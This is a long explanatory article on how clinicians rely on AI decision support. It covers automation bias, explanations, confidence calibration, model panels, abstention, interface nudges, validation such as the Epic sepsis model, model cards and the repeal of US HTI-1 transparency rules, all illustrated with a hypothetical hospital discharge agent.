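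When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

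Those drops are probably larger than a hospital would see. The AI was simulated, no patient was at risk, and Sánchez points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems in clinical use. The published comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images without the AI. But the order of the groups is plausible, and the experiment shows that a system can mislead experts by suggesting only a category, without giving any reasons.

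Experience had a similar effect in the dermatology research. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the likely skin disease from a photograph. Xu and colleagues found that experienced physicians benefited from AI whether or not it was right, and that written explanations did not mislead them as they had misled the lay people. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author's conclusion that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

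This comparison may understate how much bad advice harms experts' accuracy. The two groups did different tasks, and the physicians' task was so hard that, without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Bad advice could therefore do little to lower their accuracy. It could do much more harm on a routine discharge decision, which physicians usually get right. In both experiments, people also did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

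An explanation can't help when the AI fails to mention something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its findings fit Mrs. K.'s case rather well. The agent never mentioned her potassium of 5.7, so her physician had no statement about it to doubt.

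### Reasoning that looks like a colleague's

Unlike a heat map, a language model's explanation reads like someone thinking. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this form invites people to defer to the model's judgement. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

A chain of thought contains phrases such as "I initially assume" and "upon reconsidering", which people associate with deliberate reasoning. These phrases can lead readers to treat the system as something that can reason. That alone does not make them defer to it, since they would not trust everyone who can reason to calculate a drug dose. Readers tend to defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, a belief encouraged by decades of publicity about machines outperforming doctors. They then accept the recommendation in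 place of their own weighing of the evidence, rather than treating it as one more piece of evidence.

Lack and colleagues illustrate the last step with a study in paediatric care. Some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts. This should have made them doubt the model, but they responded that "the model must know something I don't".

They also warn that readers may generalise too far. A physician who has read 30 of an agent's sensible paragraphs about heart failure may assume that it is equally good with dementia. A human colleague who reasoned that well about one disease would usually be competent with the other, but a model may not be.

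Those who argue that visible reasoning can increase deference acknowledge that it does not necessarily do so. In the dermatology study, lay people behaved as the argument predicts, but experienced physicians did not. The explanations in that study were short justifications that a language model wrote for another program's prediction, not a chain of thought. Nobody appears to have tested the argument directly by showing clinicians the same right and wrong recommendations with and without the model's reasoning.

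Lack and colleagues nevertheless recommend discouraging users from asking models for reasons, which goes further than the evidence supports. It would deprive the physician of the useful detail "sample two days old" along with the fluent paragraph around it. Their stronger point is that a reader may still accept a wrong answer even when its explanation is perfectly faithful, so better research on faithfulness would not by itself solve this problem.

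### When checking costs less than accepting

Whether people use an explanation to check an AI's answer may depend mostly on how much work it saves them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. Checking it takes some, and people do it when it seems worth the trouble. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

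They argue that earlier experiments failed because the explanations didn't save any work. In one, an AI estimated a meal's calories from a photograph and explained the total by listing an estimate for each ingredient. Checking those estimates is about as hard as estimating the total, so participants had little reason to do it.

Five experiments tested the account with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were when working alone. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

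In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, because people could easily solve the mazes themselves. It reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50), which were slow to solve alone but quick to solve by following the path. The researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes too, but did not find one. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. For example, a highlighted path was easier to use than a written list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

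The same reasoning applies to the discharge agent. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong because of an outdated blood result. If the physician has to spend five minutes per patient checking the laboratory system, catching one error takes 100 minutes. Few physicians would keep that up. If the agent's message shows the date of each result, the check takes perhaps ten seconds, and catching one error takes less than four minutes. A paragraph about why normal potassium matters after heart failure would be a good explanation, but it would not save the physician any time.

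In medicine, an explanation rarely settles whether the AI is right. A heat map, for example, still leaves the radiologist to decide whether there is pneumonia, which was the original task. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI has improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy, where the clinician can easily inspect a marked spot, but did not improve diagnosis in a trial of open-ended cases, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. He presents this as an untested hypothesis.

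Some clinical results fit the account. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations modelled on a dermatologist's own. Such explanations should be relatively quick to compare with the image. With them, 34 of the dermatologists did better, but 20 did worse. In a breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 28 clinicians became less accurate as researchers added detail to the explanations. More detailed explanations take longer to check.

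However, it is easy to fit results to the theory afterwards, and Jabbour's fit less well. Colour over the bones was about as obvious an error as a heat map can show, and clinicians still followed the biased model. Perhaps they did not recognise the error. If so, an explanation has to be one that its intended reader can check quickly, and the only way to find out whether they can is to time them on cases where the agent is wrong.

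### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Perhaps the most striking example comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

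The physicians with access could therefore have gained a great deal by relying on the model more. Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that impression. The trial did not measure which of these happened. Its model is now far behind the best, so physicians who make poor use of a model today are probably missing better advice.

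Advice can also go unused in real clinics. Ud Din and colleagues describe a hospital that added an AI reading with a heat map to chest X-rays in its emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. Strong and colleagues found other studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error, even though it performed no worse than expected overall.

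The same people can accept some of an AI's errors and reject some of its correct answers. Lay people in the skin cancer experiment did both. They rejected enough correct answers that, with AI support, they were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the AI.

Explanations should help here because a reason gives clinicians grounds to change their minds, and the gains in the table of four displays suggest that they do help. Clinicians can also reject good advice when it comes without a reason. In the citation study, physicians turned down two-thirds of CORA's useful corrections when they saw no supporting source.

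Hospitals are more likely to notice bad advice that staff accepted than good advice that they rejected. If Mrs. K. had gone home with a potassium of 5.7 and collapsed, there would have been an investigation. Suppose instead that her physician, shaken by the near miss, rejects the agent's next ten recommendations without reading them, nine of which are right. Nine patients then spend an unnecessary night or two in hospital, and nobody files an incident report.

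## Confidence signals and displays that prompt checking

If the agent marked the recommendations most likely to be wrong, Mrs. K.'s physician could check those instead of having to accept or reject everything. The simplest mark is a number, such as "80% sure". The number is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that about 80 of every 100 recommendations marked 80% are right.

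### Testing whether 80% means 80%

A hospital can test calibration by grouping past recommendations by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. These figures for 200 discharge recommendations are invented:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% |

The agent is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but not at 95%. Among the 80 recommendations marked 95%, the physician would expect four mistakes, but there are 16. Researchers often reduce such a table to one figure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of recommendations that were right, weighted by group size. Here it is (80 × 15) ÷ 200 = 6 percentage points. A vendor could present that as a good result, although all the overconfidence is in the recommendations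 that a physician is least likely to check.

An agent's confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated without helping a physician decide whom to check first. This would happen if the agent reported 78% confidence for every patient and was right 78% of the time.

### The number a language model gives

A language model writes "80% sure" the same way it writes any other words, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of general questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence, but their real chance of being right was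 about 10%. This pattern is unfortunate for a hospital, because physicians most need a warning in hard cases.

Newer models can report confidence that better matches their accuracy, at least on ordinary exam questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right on 83% and reported 81% confidence on average. GPT-4o was right on 78% and reported 91%, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right on half and reported 99%. Adding a warning that clinical details might be missing barely lowered any model's confidence.

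The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose it in only 19% of cases. The test is slightly unfair because the questions still contained all their clinical details, so a model that knew the missing answer had some reason not to call the information insufficient. In another 19% of cases, GPT-5 picked a wrong option with at least 80% confidence, which is harder to excuse. GPT-4o did this in 43% of cases.

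Even an accurate confidence score reflects only what the agent has read. With a potassium of 4.3 on the screen, 95% confidence in discharging Mrs. K. might have been reasonable. The agent never retrieved the 5.7 result, so that result could not lower the score.

### Running the agent again

Software can run the agent 20 times on the same patient and count how often it gives the same answer, instead of asking it how sure it is. If the agent recommends discharge 11 times and keeping the patient nine times, someone should review the case. Even when the answer stays the same, the stated reasons may change from run to run.

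Strong agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models. They scored agreement on a scale where 100 means that every run gave the same answer. The average was 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. When an agent-style search supplied reference material, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the two agreement scores moved closer together, to 96.8 and 93.0, which made the remaining mistakes harder to spot by this method.

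Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed GPT-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions, each asked 50 times. For about three-quarters of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but better models may have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent.

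Repetition also misses any fault that is the same in every run. The out-of-date copy of the laboratory data would have returned 4.3 all 20 times.

### Asking other models

A model from another company may catch an error that the first one repeats, provided that the two tend to make different mistakes. The best models often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. A formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

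effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.56. Three models therefore gave 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent opinions. The formula measures how much information the votes carry, not how often the majority is right. Adding weaker open models increased the number of independent opinions, but a panel of 11 models was right slightly less often than the three strong models (91.5% versus 93.3%).

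Those were general tests, but medical ones show similar overlap. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems assessed 32 difficult cases from real patients, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Wind and colleagues found that all three models in a panel gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of questions. A hospital that treats a unanimous panel as safe would accept all of those wrong answers.

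### Saying nothing

An agent can also abstain, or withhold a recommendation, when it is not sure enough. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even very accurate models often fail to do this on medical questions. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped, while using larger models or more elaborate instructions made little difference. The discharge agent should therefore have "cannot tell" as an option, alongside "discharge" and "keep in hospital".

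Abstaining helps only to the extent that the agent's confidence predicts whether it is right. If the agent in the calibration table withheld every recommendation with confidence below 95%, the physician would lose 120 of the 200 recommendations, and the share that were right would rise only from 78% to 80%. The display must also show when the agent has abstained. The agent lists patients who could go home, so a missing name might mean that the patient is unfit to leave or that the agent could not decide.

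Users differ in how they react when an AI withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the rest, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own view. People who felt less expert tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment isolates the reaction to withholding. If clinicians react similarly, a consultant may welcome an agent that gives advice only sometimes, while a first-year doctor may lose trust in it.

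### The traffic-light trial

A randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combined a warning about the model's general accuracy with ratings from a panel of three models. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

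One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for the recommendation in front of them. The panel's average confidence in that recommendation determined the colour. The trial's registered plan sets out the rules:

| Light | Average confidence of the three rating models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
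| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red. The light is deliberately hard to turn green, and a standard safety warning stays on the screen even when it is green.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the loss that flawed advice caused in the team's earlier trial, though the advice in that trial came from an older model. The true benefit could be small, but few explanations tested against wrong advice have done as well.

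The trial tested the light, the numerical rating and the reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy together, and it had only two groups, so it cannot show which of them produced the gain. If the reminder produced most of the gain, a hospital could get most of the benefit from one printed sentence, without running three models to rate every recommendation.

Using planted errors may also have made the light look more effective than it is. A rating model has a good chance of detecting a serious mistake that a person has inserted into an otherwise sound answer. It is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made itself, and the registered plan lists GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice, as one of the three raters. On a real ward, the errors that models share would be the most likely to get a green light. A trial that used errors the model made on its own would be a harder test and more useful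 to a buyer.

### One recommendation or several options

A display can also show physicians less information to keep them thinking. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians had to decide how much fluid and which blood-pressure drugs to give over the next four hours. The study's AI system finds similar past patients and compares how many died under each treatment.

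The experiment included 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each decided on four to six difficult cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments, with AI advice for all but one case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose one with the top rating.

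| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, and significantly better than the format that showed options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less direct formats to protect physicians from poor advice. No format differed significantly from having no advice, so the experiment does not establish that any of them helps.

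The right-hand column shows that the AI was often wrong on these cases, yet physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They seem to have used it as a starting point. When the advice was poor, 39% of their choices were one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different drug plan, compared with 26% for physicians without AI. That difference could be due to chance. When the advice was good, 21% of their choices were one step away, compared with 49% without AI, and this difference was statistically significant. They also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good.

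A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt as if somebody were watching. Those who saw several options complained that interpreting them took effort, and one found it frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the third group, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

The researchers chose difficult cases, so the results may not hold for routine ones. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a vaguer display makes people think more. They are also another reason to give the person who approves a discharge more choices than yes or no, since "discharge after a repeat potassium test" is only one step from "discharge today".

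### A display for ward managers

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied a management decision, whereas nearly all the other experiments here involve a clinician deciding about one patient. Their prototype forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days, then suggests changes to the rota. The 16 participants were all at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses.

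The forecast appeared as a line, and one version added a shaded band showing the range of likely values. A wider band meant a less certain forecast. When asked which day was most uncertain, participants often chose the day when the band was highest, not widest. If the band ran from seven to eight nurses on Monday and from three to seven on Tuesday, this mistake would lead them to choose Monday, although Tuesday's forecast is less certain.

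They read the rest of the chart well. Their answers were scored from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed days and wrongly named ones. They averaged at least 0.94 when naming days that needed a change to the rota, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when naming the most or least certain days. A note explaining the band did not fix the problem.

The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. This drop was unrelated to how well people answered, and much of it probably came from confusion, although lower confidence might be appropriate when a forecast is shaky. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A written warning could include that advice, such as "Tuesday: probably five nurses needed, possibly seven; arrange one on call". Rollwagen and colleagues also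 recommend replacing the bands with text warnings or coloured risk categories.

The prototype also gave short reasons for its suggested changes, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Most participants liked the reasons, but on average they accepted 4.5 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.4 without. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on acceptance. Eye tracking showed that when reasons were shown, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the rota. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people instead of helping them check. A manager who looks less at the rota is less likely to notice that a suggestion leaves the night shift short.

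### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital can also withhold the AI's advice until the physician has recorded a decision. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning any feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Medicine already has low-technology ones, such as checklists and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

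According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, committing to a judgement first reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. The skin disease experiments fit this finding: people did worse when the AI was wrong if they had seen its suggestion before forming a view. But the method can fail. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Physicians using CORA answered every question alone first, but many still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

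*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which the features that reduced over-reliance most were often those that users found frustrating or cumbersome. A physician who resents having to enter a first judgement can click either answer to get past the step, and the hospital would then have a record of a judgement that the physician never made.

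Deciding before seeing the recommendation could take a lot of time with the discharge agent. A physician who sees Mrs. K.'s name on the morning list already knows what the agent recommends, so the physician would have to decide about every patient on the ward before seeing the list. Much of the agent's value is in saving the physician from doing this. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that speed, a ward of 25 patients would take about 44 minutes each morning, although the ward round would cover some of this anyway.

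Asking clinicians for a first judgement on only a sample of patients would take less work, and the hospital would need such a sample anyway to measure appropriate reliance, but this would not protect the other patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes such an audit and gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's overall error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%, and if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases. On a yes-or-no decision such as discharge, the two would agree in all 15 cases, so comparing their answers would reveal none of those errors.

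## Test results, documentation and monitoring

To find the mistakes that the agent and the physician share, a hospital has to compare the agent's recommendations with what later happened to the patients. Such evidence also suits executives, who don't review individual patients' results but must decide whether to keep using the agent. They can learn how often it was right in tests, what its vendor disclosed and whether its performance has declined, without needing explanations of individual decisions.

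### The case for testing over explanation

Some researchers think test results should come first for doctors too. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of single predictions are too unreliable for clinicians to depend on. A radiologist looking at a heat map, for instance, assumes that the model used the same features in the highlighted area that a radiologist would. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data was not used to train it, in as many different populations as possible. Developers could still use explanation methods to look for faults in the model as a whole.

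*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares black-box models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear how lithium steadies mood, but doctors used both because patients improved. London adds that medicine's causal theories are often wrong, so insisting on an explanation can favour a plausible idea over a tested one.

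Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats can lead to sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results were published in 1991, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

The comparison with drugs sets a standard that few AI tools meet. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that under 2% of AI devices cleared in the United States had support from randomised trials. A vendor who cites aspirin to excuse a missing explanation should therefore have to show trial results for its own product. Unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same in every hospital, an agent also depends on the local record system and may change whenever its vendor updates it.

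Critics of the testing-first view point out that tests describe past patients. A model that did well in city hospitals in 2019 may do badly in a rural hospital today. A model can also score well on tests by relying on a dangerous pattern. The pneumonia models, for example, treated asthma as protective, and a person noticed this only by reading the rules.

A physician also learns little about one patient from an average. If the agent is right about 92% of patients, the physician still has to work out whether Mrs. K., who has just started a new medication, is among the other 8%. Testers could report results for patients more like her, but those results would be less certain because a narrower group contains fewer patients.

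Better testing does not help a patient contest a decision. A test result of "92%" gives Mrs. K. nothing specific to dispute, but if the stated reason is that she "has help at home with her tablets", she can point out that her daughter is away.

Test results should determine whether a hospital uses an agent, while explanations of the agent's decisions help with deciding what to do for an individual patient. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the American Medical Association (AMA) commits to promoting explainability and developing a framework for validating decision-support tools. A hospital that has to choose which to do first should start with testing, because a persuasive explanation can make people more likely to follow a bad model's advice.

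### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of an untested score is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplied with its record system and hundreds of American hospitals used. Epic's own documents gave it an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, ran it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, their published figures give this table:

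| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | **6,971** | **31,484** | **38,455** |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Many correct alerts were of little use because staff were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so at most one alert in 38 could have helped.

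The sepsis model was right in 80% of stays, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been right in 93%, since most patients do not have sepsis. The more useful figures for an executive are the share of sepsis cases the model missed and the share of its alerts that were false.

Any hospital with the model could have found this out by running it on its own past patients, or on current ones with the alerts hidden from staff (a silent trial). Its clinicians would need to agree on a definition of sepsis and an alert threshold beforehand, and count only alerts that came before the sepsis began. The test need not be large. If the model caught 33 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 25% to 43%, which is bad enough to stop a purchase. At Michigan's sepsis rate, 100 cases would come from about 1,500 hospital stays.

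The test results depend heavily on the timing of the alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) studied the same model but excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.62 to about the level of guessing. The model had apparently been relying on signs of the doctors' own suspicions in the tests and treatments they ordered, much as the discharge agent might rely on "home tomorrow?" in a colleague's note.

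Reading the model might have revealed that dependence. It was a logistic regression, a relatively simple formula, but Epic kept the details private. A clinician who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs could have guessed that some alerts would come too late. But reading the formula would not have produced the 67% figure, so the case supports both openness and testing.

Epic objected that the Michigan study ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the score. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The 67% figure therefore describes the old version. But a model trained separately at each hospital differs slightly from one hospital to another, so a good result at one is weaker evidence for the next, and local testing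 matters more than before.

### What a model card contains

Before a purchase, a hospital may have little to go on except the vendor's documents. A model card is a standard summary of how a model was built, tested and meant to be used. The Regulatory Review lists nine categories of information that an American rule required for predictive tools. This invented card uses them for the readmission-risk model that the discharge agent calls:

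| Category | Entry on the card | What a lay reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the tool | Estimates the chance of return within 30 days; vendor paid for development | The vendor also paid for the evidence |
| Purpose | Planning follow-up after discharge | The agent uses it for something else |
| Uses to avoid | Deciding whether to discharge; dialysis patients | The agent's use is one the vendor warned against |
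| Development data | 240,000 discharges from five city hospitals, 2016–2019 | No rural patients, and none since the pandemic |
| Fairness | Compared results by age and sex | Nobody checked patients who need an interpreter |
| Outside validation | One hospital, 2020 | Not this hospital, and not recently |
| Performance | AUC of 0.74 | It ranks patients fairly well, but 12% may not mean 12% |
| Maintenance | Vendor reviews performance yearly | Ask for the last review |
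| Updates | None since 2021 | Ask why |

None of the entries requires knowledge of machine learning. The second and third are the most valuable because they show a mistake by the hospital. The vendor built the score to plan care for patients already going home, but the agent uses it as a reason to send patients home.

A card is limited because the vendor writes it, and vendors sometimes exaggerate. It also covers only one tool, so even if the risk model, the language model and the guideline search each had an excellent card, none would show how often the whole agent recommends the wrong discharge.

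### The American rule and its removal

The United States required such disclosures for about two years. The rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification programme for record software. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023). After that, certified software with a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

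Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in one of Medicare's incentive programmes. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals reported having certified software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* interprets the rule as covering even a readmission model that a hospital built itself, if the model gave patient-specific recommendations within certified software.

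In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, to abolish it. ONC's main reason, quoted in Healthcare Dive (2025), was that it had no public evidence that the cards had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to drop faulty algorithms or test them on local data. ONC also wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or background to use the cards, that technology companies outside the certification programme did not face the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

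The California Department of Justice (2026) objected to each of these reasons in a letter that February. It had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they used commercial algorithms. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. It argued that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. It responded to the complaint about unequal treatment by saying that nearly all hospitals use certified software, so the standard matters across the industry even if some companies are not subject to it.

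The evidence from California shows convincingly that hospitals lacked information, but not that the cards fixed the problem. Survey respondents can call transparency important without giving anything up for it. ONC's case has a similar weakness, since less than a year is a short time to publish evidence of better care. Researchers could settle part of the dispute fairly cheaply by asking hospital purchasing committees to choose among several tools, some with known faults, and showing the cards to only half of the committees.

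ONC also seems to have made the mistake of judging the cards by whether doctors read them. A doctor on a night shift will not open a card, but a purchasing or safety committee might. The Regulatory Review made this argument before the final decision, and Nonalgorithmic reports that some of the public comments did too. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the American Hospital Association was among those who wanted to keep the decision-support requirements.

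ONC published the final HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. It still removed the source attributes and the risk-management duty, effective 28 December. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

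The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. Hospitals will probably not receive much of it, because ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than directly cut prices. Meanwhile, hospitals take on more of the checking. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and require them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital, the kind of buyer that a national minimum helped most, has much less bargaining power.

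### The AMA framework applied to the discharge agent

The AMA published its non-binding framework for clinical agents on 13 October 2026. Its central principle, quoted in Kallur's summary for the National Law Review, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework covers four topics: the agent's function, the evidence and the risk if it fails, its authority and the oversight it needs, and who is accountable.

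The first topic is useful because it makes a hospital assess each of the discharge agent's jobs separately. The agent has at least three, and good evidence that it does one well doesn't show that it does the others well.

| Function | Evidence before launch | Risk if it fails | Authority and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the record | Clinicians compare 200 summaries with the charts | Physician misses a fact, such as the daughter's absence | Writes summaries without approval, with links to the chart |
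| Recommends discharge | Silent trial on the hospital's own patients | Patient goes home too early | Recommends only; physician decides |
| Books appointments | Staff check every booking for a month | Patient misses follow-up | Books without approval, but only what staff can move |

The AMA suggests that the strength of the evidence should match the harm a failure could cause. The silent trial for discharge should therefore be the most demanding of the three tests. For a few weeks, the agent would write its list each morning without the ward seeing it, and reviewers would later compare the list with what the physicians decided and how the patients fared. Disagreements need particular care because the physician may have been wrong.

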